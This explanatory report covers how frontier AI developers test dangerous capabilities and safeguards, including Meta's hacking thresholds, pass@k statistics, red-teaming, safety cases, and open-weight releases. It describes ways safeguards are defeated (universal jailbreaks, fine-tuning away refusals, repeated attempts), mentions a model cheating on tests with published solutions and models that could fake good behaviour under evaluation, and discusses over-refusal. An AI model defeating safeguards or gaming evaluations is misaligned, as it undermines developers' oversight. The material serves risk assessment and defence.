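| **Tests find no dangerous abilities** | Probably safe through an API or as published weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| **Tests find dangerous abilities** | May be safe through a restricted API; the developer should not publish the weights and must protect them from theft | Not ready for any release without stronger safeguards |

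The bottom-left case shows most clearly why the release approach matters. A company that looked only at the model's refusals might publish the weights of a dangerous model, and anyone could then remove its safeguards. If the company looked only at the model's abilities, it might withhold a model that it could have offered fairly safely through an API.

Bowen and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They estimated ability with multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. To measure compliance, they rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75% for ability, Claude about 55% and Gemini about 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, and the other three with 10–15%.

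The tests cannot determine what the highest acceptable score for ability should be. If it is 60%, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, o1 might be acceptable through an API, and the other two might be safe even as published weights. If it is 80%, all four might be suitable for release.

This was a demonstration rather than a real safety assessment. It covered only chemistry, and 39 requests are too few to measure small differences. Bowen and colleagues also had no helpful-only versions of the four models, so they relied on multiple-choice questions mild enough that the released models almost always answered them. This gives only a minimum estimate of ability. In a separate experiment with Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, they removed most of the refusals by fine-tuning, and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed about the same. This is some evidence that making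 a helpful-only model need not damage the abilities testers want to measure.

One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. Whether a model refuses hardly matters if it cannot help with a catastrophe, and what it could do may not matter if it reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that knowing both still helps a company plan, for example by showing whether its safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. This is true, but they partly concede the objection as it applies to the present release.

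A better reply is that neither argument is complete. Testers may miss an ability the model has, and a new jailbreak may get past safeguards that stopped earlier ones. A company with both results has some protection if one of them is wrong.

Another objection is that a helpful-only model would be worth stealing, a risk Bowen and colleagues would address with strict security. They also accept that their proposal mainly concerns misuse and may reveal little about a model that deceives its developers.

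When Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' reports, they found that few included results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had published detailed comparisons of the two for o1. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic mostly reported results without them. Meta published a single sentence on its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1, reporting no "meaningful uplift". Meta's reporting has improved considerably since then, and its 2026 reports on Muse Spark include both kinds of results.

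### Getting the most out of the model

Elicitation matters because a low score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not bring it out. When the model is tested as an agent, elicitation takes roughly four steps.

Meta promises to test with a scaffold suited to the task and a model it has trained or prompted to use tools. For Muse Spark's hacking tests, Meta used a simple loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons about what to do, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. The model could run Python programs, type commands into Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and install more tools.

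Adding a tool does not always help. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes attempts to make gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, as dangerous as possible. Most of the improvement in biology came from a browsing tool and from training the model not to refuse. In hacking, however, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Further training on hacking also did little, probably because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. Wei and colleagues obtained a much larger gain with a small budget. The gain from elicitation seems to depend on how much work the developer has already done, so testers have to measure it for each model and each risk.

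**Tests should let the model work for long enough.** Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, so a limit on tokens effectively limits how long a model can think and act. Meta lets its agents continue until they reach the most text the model can handle at once, or until more tokens stop improving the score. In the hacking tests, Muse Spark could go further by summarising its earlier work and starting again, up to ten times, for a total of about a million tokens.

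Testing with a small token budget can even make the more dangerous of two models look safer. Meta compared two versions of Muse Spark on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges from past competitions. With roughly 10,000 tokens of output per attempt, the older version solved about 42% and the newer one about 35%, because the newer model spent longer reasoning before it produced its first solutions. With a large budget, the older version levelled off at 65% and the newer one reached 93%.

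**Tests should give the model more than one attempt.** A model's output varies, so it may succeed after failing once, and attackers can often retry too. Muse Spark's score on Cybench rose from 65.4% with one attempt to 79.0% with ten and 82.2% with thirty. Meta also let the model submit up to 100 answers within each attempt, because human competitors can submit as many as they like. Allowing only one answer lowered the single-attempt score by 5.6 percentage points.

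**Meta reviews transcripts** of the agent's work for failures that have little to do with ability, such as those caused by a broken tool or a badly worded instruction. Testers can fix these problems and run the test again. Transcripts can also reveal false successes. In the Muse Spark tests, an AI reviewer checked every success for cheating, and people checked the ones it flagged. On two challenges, the model had sometimes used solutions published online, and Meta marked those successes as failures.

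The transcripts may also show that testers have more to do. On a test of reproducing known security flaws in real software, Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 used debuggers and similar tools in well under 10% of its attempts. Its success rate was 73% when it used a debugger and 57% when it did not. Meta attributed this to inconsistent use of the tools rather than a lack of ability. The model may have chosen the debugger on easier tasks. But if the debugger itself made the difference, an attacker could raise the model's success rate by telling it to use one, and Meta's 59.0% result on that test would be too low.

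However hard they try, testers cannot prove that a model's score has reached its maximum. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a margin for techniques that people discover after release, or treating the results as valid only for a limited time.

### Meta's two-stage rule for hacking

Meta puts more effort into testing hacking ability when a release would let people do more with the model.

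| Planned release | How Meta tests hacking ability |
|---|---|
| Use inside Meta, or continued development | The base model |
| Meta's own apps, or an API without fine-tuning | The model with added scaffolding and relevant tools |
| An API with fine-tuning, or published weights | All of the above, plus further training to draw out the model's abilities |

The last row reflects the fact that outsiders can train the model themselves, so testing for published weights is a separate subject. The first row is harder to justify. Meta's engineers can connect a model to better tools than most customers have, so testing the base model alone could underestimate what it can do inside the company. The risk of misuse may be lower because Meta knows its staff. That is a reason to judge the risk differently, but it doesn't justify a weaker test of what the model can do.

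Meta uses two stages to test whether a model can break into networks and discover software flaws. It starts with simple challenges, each with a single target and few defences, that take only a few steps to solve. These include puzzles from past competitions, so even "professional-level" sets such as Cybench count as simple. Meta measures *pass@10*, the chance that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts.

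If the model reaches 75% in any category of challenge, such as cryptography or web security, Meta provisionally rates that deployment "high" risk and holds it back until harder tests are complete. In the harder tests, the model might have to break into a company-sized network with standard defences or find and exploit serious flaws in a large body of real code. Meta would confirm the "high" rating if, for example, the model completed one difficult network attack from start to finish within ten attempts without setting off an alarm, or produced working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

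Testing in two stages makes sense because simple tests take far fewer resources than hard ones. The simple tests should be more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real risk.

But Meta's framework describes the trigger for the second stage inconsistently. In one place, a model that scores below 75% in all categories is no worse than "moderate", which implies that reaching 75% in any one category triggers the second stage. In another, Meta says it will proceed to harder tests if a model is "below established thresholds pass@10 ≥ 75% within any category". Read literally, this would send weak models to the harder tests and exempt a model that did well in every category. In an earlier passage, the trigger is performing as well as human experts.

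The wording is almost certainly a drafting error. Read literally, the rule would have exempted Muse Spark 1.1 from the harder tests, because the model scored above 75% in every Cybench category even with one attempt. But Meta ran those tests, and said it did so because the model had passed the simple stage. A company should still fix a mistake like this in the rule that decides whether it may release a model.

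### What ten attempts do to a score

A model can reach 75% on pass@10 while failing most of the time. Suppose that it has the same chance *p* of solving a challenge on every attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of failing once is 1 − p, and the chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10. Therefore:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

If the model succeeds on 8% of attempts, pass@10 is about 57%, well below the trigger. If a better scaffold doubles the success rate to 16%, pass@10 rises to about 83%, and Meta would provisionally rate the deployment "high". The same model would therefore be below the trigger in a plain chat app but above it when an API customer adds the scaffold.

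The threshold corresponds to a success rate of about 13% per attempt, so a smaller improvement can be enough to cross it. A relative increase of 40%, as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, would raise a model's success rate per attempt from 10% to 14% and its pass@10 from 65% to 78%.

The independence assumption suits a laboratory, where testers can reset the target after every attempt. Wei and colleagues distinguish such settings from *stateful* ones, in which an attempt leaves lasting changes. A failed break-in may lock an account or alert the defenders, so the attacker may never get ten tries. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than ten independent attempts would suggest.

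Testers do not know *p* and have to estimate it. They could run exactly ten attempts and see whether any succeeded, but this gives only a yes or a no for each challenge and depends heavily on luck. The standard method, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that Meta cites for its definition, is to run a larger number of attempts, *n*, and count the successes, *c*. Testers then calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* of those attempts would include at least one success:

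pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts that all failed. With 3 successes in 30 attempts, the formula gives a pass@10 of about 72%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the simpler formula gives 65%. The simpler formula gives too low an answer on average, even though the observed success rate is an unbiased estimate of *p*. Near the 75% threshold, that difference could decide whether Meta runs the harder tests.

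Testers should apply the formula to each challenge separately and then average the results. Averaging the success rates first can give a very different answer, because repeated attempts help only where the model has some chance of succeeding. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of Cybench on a single attempt. If every challenge had been equally difficult, ten attempts would have raised its score above 99.9%. Its measured score over ten attempts was 79.0%, largely because it never solved 7 of the 40 challenges.

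This also affects which tools matter most. Suppose a test has two challenges, and the model solves the first on 32% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate is 16%, as in the earlier example, but its pass@10 is only about 49% instead of 83%. A scaffold that doubles the success rate on the first challenge to 64% raises pass@10 to only 50%. A tool that doesn't help with the first challenge but lets the model solve the second on 20% of attempts raises pass@10 to about 94%, even though the average success rate is lower than with the scaffold (26% against 32%).

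## Testing the safeguards and deciding on release

If a planned release would exceed the risk limit without safeguards, the developer has to show that the safeguards will bring the risk back within it. For Meta, that means reducing a "high" baseline risk to a residual risk of "moderate or lower". After capability tests have measured what the model can do, safeguard tests measure how hard it would be for someone to get dangerous help from the finished product.

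The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, recommends five steps in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans how to retest them, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The first step is to turn a policy into a claim that a tester can try to prove wrong. For example, the customer rule "Users may not use the model for fraud" could become "The safeguards must stop a person without programming skills from using this app to scam thousands of people." AISI also advises developers to specify which kinds of attackers they have in mind and to state their assumptions.

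### Testing safeguards separately and together

AISI distinguishes between system safeguards, which stop people who have access to the product from getting harmful help, access safeguards, which keep such people out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working. A chat app might have these:

| Safeguard | Kind | How to test it | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | System | Send dangerous requests, both plainly worded and disguised | A user rewords the request or splits it into harmless-looking parts |
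| Filters on requests and answers | System | Repeat the attacks with the filters on | A disguise that fools the model also fools the filter |
| Identity checks and account bans | Access | Have a separate team try to get new accounts after a ban | People use borrowed or stolen identities |
| Rewards for reported jailbreaks, and quick fixes | Maintenance | Measure the time from discovery to repair | Attackers keep their methods to themselves |

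Developers can also act earlier, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. But the Frontier Model Forum notes in its survey of safeguards that a user may be able to paste the missing information into the conversation.

The Forum recommends testing safeguards separately and together. Separate tests show which safeguard is weak, while a combined test can reveal problems that arise only when the safeguards interact. Suppose refusal training lets through 10% of dangerous requests, and a filter also lets through 10%. If they fail independently, 1% of dangerous requests will get past both, but if the same wording fools both, as many as 10% could. The developer cannot tell which is true without attacking the two together.

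Account bans are awkward to include in such a test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest letting the main group of testers keep their accounts, but telling them each time they would have been banned and adding a time penalty to their score. A second group tries to get past the identity checks, and the time they need determines the size of the penalty. If a new account takes two days to get, a tester who worked for ten hours and would have been banned three times gets a score of six days and ten hours.

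### Three rates to report

The *refusal rate* is the share of dangerous requests that the model declines. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that get harmful help despite the safeguards. The *false refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that the product blocks.

The first two do not always add up to 100%. A model may answer a dangerous request with something useless, or refuse and then reveal the important part anyway. Clymer and colleagues would therefore grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards).

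The false refusal rate matters because a product that blocked everything would score perfectly on the other two measures. False refusals are hard to avoid in biology, for example, because the methods for making vaccines can also help someone produce a dangerous virus, as SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains. A strict filter will therefore hinder legitimate research.

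False refusals also limit how harshly a company can respond to a blocked request. Suppose people send an app 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that blocks 98% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones will block 98 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one in a thousand blocked requests is dangerous, so the company can't sensibly ban people after a single block. In the system Clymer and colleagues describe, repeated suspicious requests lead first to a temporary suspension, then to a warning and a ban, and a person reviews the worst cases.

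### What a 2% failure rate means for someone who keeps trying

Suppose 2% of dangerous requests get through, and each attempt is independent of the others. The simple formula for pass@10 works here too, with 35 attempts instead of ten, and gives the chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 51%.

A safeguard that works 98% of the time will probably fail against someone who can try 35 times.

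Banning accounts reduces the number of tries an attacker gets. If the company closes an account after five blocked requests, each account offers about a 10% chance of success, and 35 failed attempts use up seven accounts. Identity checks make each account slower and riskier to get.

Monitoring helps most when an attacker needs many answers. At a 2% success rate, getting 20 separate answers takes 1,000 attempts on average. The company may notice a pattern in those attempts and close the account before the attacker has everything they need.

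Failures are often correlated, which can make the risk lower or higher than the simple calculation gives. If 2% of requests always get through and the rest never do, sending the same blocked request 35 times won't get an answer. But an attacker who finds a method that works can use it again. A *universal jailbreak* is a method that gets round the safeguards for almost any request. With one, an attacker needs about 20 attempts to get 20 answers, instead of 1,000, and can publish the method for others to use.

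### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 1%. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with the result, set the chance of 300 straight failures to 5% and solve for the rate, *p*:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%.

If 1% of attacks worked, testers who tried 300 attacks would still see all of them fail about one time in twenty. So 300 straight failures let testers rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above 1%. At a 1% success rate, someone who made 35 independent attempts would have about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once.

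If no attempt succeeds, testers can estimate the upper limit on the success rate by dividing three by the number of attempts. They therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a success to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

Even then, the calculation is valid only if the testers' attempts are a random sample of the attacks people will make after release. Testers can't sample attacks that haven't been invented yet, and real attackers will concentrate on the methods that work.

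### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of questions is cheap to run and makes models easy to compare. But it can't use each refusal to plan the next attempt, as a person can. Developers may also train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on the questions in the set. To reduce this risk, Meta keeps some of its refusal tests away from the teams that train its models.

A test with adaptive attackers can measure how long they need to succeed. AISI had experts look for universal jailbreaks and recorded how long they took. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reports that the time needed for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so checking only whether one existed would have missed the improvement.

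Two models are too few to show a trend across the industry. AISI found that robustness varied widely between systems, usually because some companies had put more effort into their defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The time human experts need to break a model's safeguards also won't always be the right measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and an attacker with such a tool may need computing power more than time.

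### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

To connect these results to a threat scenario, a developer needs to know whether the extra effort would make people fail or give up. Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model" for this. They estimate yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *a* is the number of people who attempt the harm each year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p(t)* is the chance of succeeding after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend. The added risk from the product is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model at all.

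Safeguards enter the calculation by making everything take longer. Suppose an attacker needs answers to *r* requests and could get through *Q* requests a day with an unprotected model. That takes r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The attacker still reaches the same chance of success, but later. The red team's results supply E(r).

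This example uses invented figures for the fraud scenario. Each year, 100 people try to build an automated scam operation. Of these, 80 give up after 30 days and 20 persist for 90 days. A successful operation steals $20 million. Getting past the safeguards takes two days for every day of useful work, so 30 days of effort produce only 10 useful days, and 90 days produce 30.

| Situation | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected successes per year |
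|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.5% | 2% | 0.8 |
| Model without safeguards | 10% | 30% | 14 |
| Model with safeguards | 2% | 10% | 3.6 |

The safeguards reduce the harm the model adds from 13.2 successful operations and $264 million in losses to 2.8 operations and $56 million. If the company's limit is $100 million, as in the earlier example, this reduction makes the release acceptable.

The result depends heavily on how long it takes to get past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak that an expert finds in several hours adds less than a day to a 30-day project. If that expert posts it online, beginners can use it too, and the yearly loss rises back towards $264 million. AISI's 40-fold improvement is progress, but it would therefore not be enough by itself to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk.

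Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. The loss would not jump immediately, because people would still need weeks to build a harmful operation. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit, so a promise to fix the problem or restrict access within one month was enough. One month would be much too slow if people could cause the harm in a few days.

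### Whether a 40% pass mark is enough

In Meta's example, a model passes the biology test under attack if at least 40% of its answers are safe, so up to 60% of attacks can succeed. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and a 94% chance in three. A safeguard this weak seems unlikely to turn a high-risk model into a moderate-risk one.

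Meta could reply that refusals are only one layer of protection. If bans, monitoring and other measures stopped 95% of what got past the refusals, only 3% of all attacks would succeed. The framework also calls the figure illustrative and allows Meta to raise it. Before releasing a high-risk model, Meta requires "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack.

This is a good answer to the objection that Meta would release a model solely because it scored 40%. But Meta also concedes that the score doesn't show that the risk is moderate. The additional evidence has to show that, and Meta sets no pass mark for it. Meta also doesn't specify whether the 40% applies to the model alone or to the model with its filters. If the filters are already included, fewer layers remain to stop the other 60%.

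A minimum on the effort needed to defeat the whole product's safeguards would be more informative. For example, Meta could require that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak within a set number of weeks. It could keep the 40% mark as a quick first check to reject obviously weak safeguards.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A developer may end up with capability scores, red-team results, estimates of how long a ban delays someone, and a plan for fixing new jailbreaks. A safety case arranges these into one argument, so that a reader can see which claim each piece of evidence supports. The example by Clymer and colleagues has three main claims:

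1. The model can push risk above the limit in only one way, by helping novices follow a particular path to harm.
2. With the safeguards in place, and with the developer responding to new attacks as promised, the risk from that path will stay below the limit.
3. The safeguards will remain in place and keep working for as long as the model is available.

The second claim needs the most support. The test requests must resemble those attackers would make, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the real ones. The testers should be more skilled than the expected attackers, have at least the same resources, and be well paid for succeeding. The model must also behave in testing as it will after release. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could support this partly by noting that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests, but that support weakens as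 models improve.

This format's main advantage is that a critic can challenge a specific claim. If a reviewer points out that the product can make phone calls but nobody tested it for phone scams, the argument is incomplete, however good the red-team results are.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one of several possible routes. A developer can instead argue that its model lacks dangerous abilities, or that society can now better withstand the harm, for example because defenders have fixed the software attackers would target.

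Critics question both the method and how companies use it. Clymer and colleagues themselves call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It treats attempts as independent and assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. If too much caution leads a company to keep raising false alarms, it will impose needless burdens and people may stop believing it. In the example, expert judgement is the only evidence for several important claims, including that the test requests are representative.

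The first claim may be even harder to establish. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company without such a list can't credibly argue that only one path matters.

Companies have also published less than a full safety case requires. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reviews how four developers defended the safety of models that might have dangerous biological abilities. OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, but the reviewer did not think either had made a complete and valid safety case. Google DeepMind gave almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they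 were.

The format still has some use despite these criticisms, because a developer that releases a high-risk model relies on claims like the ones above whether or not it writes them down. But a safety case cannot make the underlying estimates more accurate, and the company writing it usually wants it to support release. AISI recommends asking outsiders to criticise the argument, which seems essential when so much of it rests on judgement.

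### What to do when the release fails

If the residual risk is too high, the developer can add safeguards, narrow access, change the product or hold the model back. In the fraud scenario, a company planning to connect its model to a browser and payment software could add a filter for scam messages, sell access only to verified businesses, or remove the payment tool. Any of these measures would alter the release, so the company would have to test it again. If none is enough, the company should not release the model.

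Anthropic has made several of these choices with its recent models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, citing the model's leap in hacking ability. In June it released the next model in two versions, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The general public got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. Requests to Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry were redirected to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

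Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreaks before the June release, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Within about three weeks, a jailbreak technique had led the US government to impose export controls, and Fable 5 had gone out of service and returned with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

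Anthropic's earlier statement may have been accurate, because its testers may have missed the technique or the technique may have been dangerous without being universal. Either way, a serious problem appeared soon after release despite a clean result beforehand. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Anthropic already knew about. Even for that technique, if each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

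Safeguards also made the public version less useful. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it published their scores side by side. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, because its hacking safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model that the safeguards had switched to. Testers can miss this sort of weakness if they study the main model and the filter but not what happens after the filter acts. Anthropic has also changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to substantially reduce false alarms, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

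Anthropic continued this arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Both are the same model, but the main residual risk with Fable is that a member of the public could defeat the filters, while with Mythos it is that an impostor could pass verification or someone inside an approved organisation could misuse the model.

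Readers could therefore learn little about either release from a single safeguard score for the model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, recommends that companies evaluate their safeguards for each major deployment configuration. It also recommends that companies add other forms of oversight where they relax the model's restrictions for trusted researchers. The report notes that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model itself and leave out parts of the wider system, such as access controls. This omission is a particular problem for Mythos, whose safety depends more on those controls.

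Narrowing access also has a drawback, because small organisations that defend important systems may find it harder to qualify than large ones. But when a model's hacking ability is useful to both attackers and defenders, giving defenders access first is probably better than giving it to everyone or to nobody.

### Who decides at Meta

To judge residual risk, Meta usually runs another threat-modelling exercise and considers how much the model would still contribute to each scenario with its safeguards in place. It takes into account the earlier evaluations, the tests of the safeguards, and incidents involving other relevant models. The research or product teams review the result, with reviewers from other fields if needed.

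The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then approves the deployment, asks for more evidence or requires more safeguards. Elsewhere, the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment and has this officer supervise the director, so the Chief AI Officer seems to have final authority. Before launch, a separate company-wide review checks that the safeguards are in place. The board oversees compliance.

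These two executives also assign the model's baseline risk grade, so the officer who oversees all the testing can decide how dangerous the model is, whether the safeguards are adequate and whether to release it. This makes it clear who is responsible, but no independent person has to agree.

Independent agreement would matter less if the limit were precise. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November models, complains that judgements about whether a model has crossed a threshold are ultimately "a function of vibes". The company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and decides. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he wants to know in advance what result would change the decision. The same complaint applies to Meta's test of whether a model is a "material factor" in a catastrophe.

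Meta also considers benefits, which it admits are as hard to measure as risks. Under its rules, benefits can't justify releasing a model whose residual risk is above moderate. They can help Meta choose between plans that meet the limit, or between a crude filter and a more precise one that blocks fewer harmless requests. In cybersecurity, benefits can also reduce the risk, since a model that helps defenders repair software leaves attackers with fewer weaknesses to exploit. When a model reaches its threshold for hacking ability, Meta promises to study the effect on both attackers and defenders, and to consider giving defenders special access.

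Benefits could also influence a decision less openly, because an executive who knows how valuable a launch would be may find it easier to conclude that the residual risk is moderate. Meta could guard against this by asking people with no stake in the launch to grade that risk before the executives consider the benefits.

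## When the model's weights will be published

Filters, account bans and identity checks work only while a model runs on computers its developer controls. Users can easily turn off a filter published alongside the weights, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

Refusal training is built into the model, but users can undo it with further training. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of versions of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Training a model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident. Some open models hardly refuse even as released. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier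 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The residual risk of an open-weight release is therefore close to its baseline risk. It may be higher than the developer's first estimate of the baseline, because users can add abilities as well as remove refusals. The largest open models still take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits who can misuse them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

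The developer also can't take the model back. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but existing copies would have kept working.

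Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, conclude that developers should set more cautious triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones. The trigger for a closed model can be higher because access controls and other safeguards reduce the risk.

### What Meta requires

In an open release, the safeguards that Meta relies on to reduce a high risk to moderate have to withstand people who can train the model further. Refusal training is unlikely to withstand this, so Meta's limit on residual risk becomes nearly a limit on the model's abilities. A model that would be dangerous without its refusals should normally fail the check for an open release, although it might pass as an app.

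Meta therefore needs a good estimate of what the model could do if someone trained it to cause harm. It promises to train the model on the risky subject, such as hacking, to try to "upper bound" its capabilities.

Meta does not specify how much data, computing power or time this training should involve. The result is an upper bound only if nobody outside Meta ever does better, and outsiders have unlimited time to try. Suppose Meta's best fine-tuned version scores 60% on the simple hacking challenges, below the 75% trigger, and somebody later finds training data or tools that lift it past the trigger. Meta could add safeguards or restrict access if the model were closed, but with an open model it would have needed to leave a margin for such improvements before release.

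### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in hacking or in biology and chemistry. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

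*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a hypothetical attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised training data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own most effective training methods. It made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing but kept its general abilities, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. It left out AI self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because it judged that gpt-oss was not close to the High level in that area.

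OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that it had rated below High. For biology, it also compared them with those of three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the best, though often by little or nothing |
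| Four biology tests run with SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated attacks on networks | Both failed every one unless given hints | Not compared |

OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker privately searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but making them against a live system would probably attract attention.

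OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. Another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

Refusals had hidden some of the model's ability. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of 20%.

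The comparison with other open models was cautious, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models and so probably underestimated them. Its estimate of the most harm gpt-oss could do is less reliable. OpenAI's training sets were fairly small, its scaffolds were simple, and it did not test adding back the hazardous biology texts that it had filtered out of the original training data. It acknowledged all of this. An attacker in 2026 can also use tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran the tests.

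### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can undo refusals, a developer might try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. OpenAI made a modest attempt at this with gpt-oss by cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. This didn't seem to help much, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced.

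O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered more aggressively. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, more than 8% of the total. A less strict version used a small AI classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

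The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the best earlier methods.

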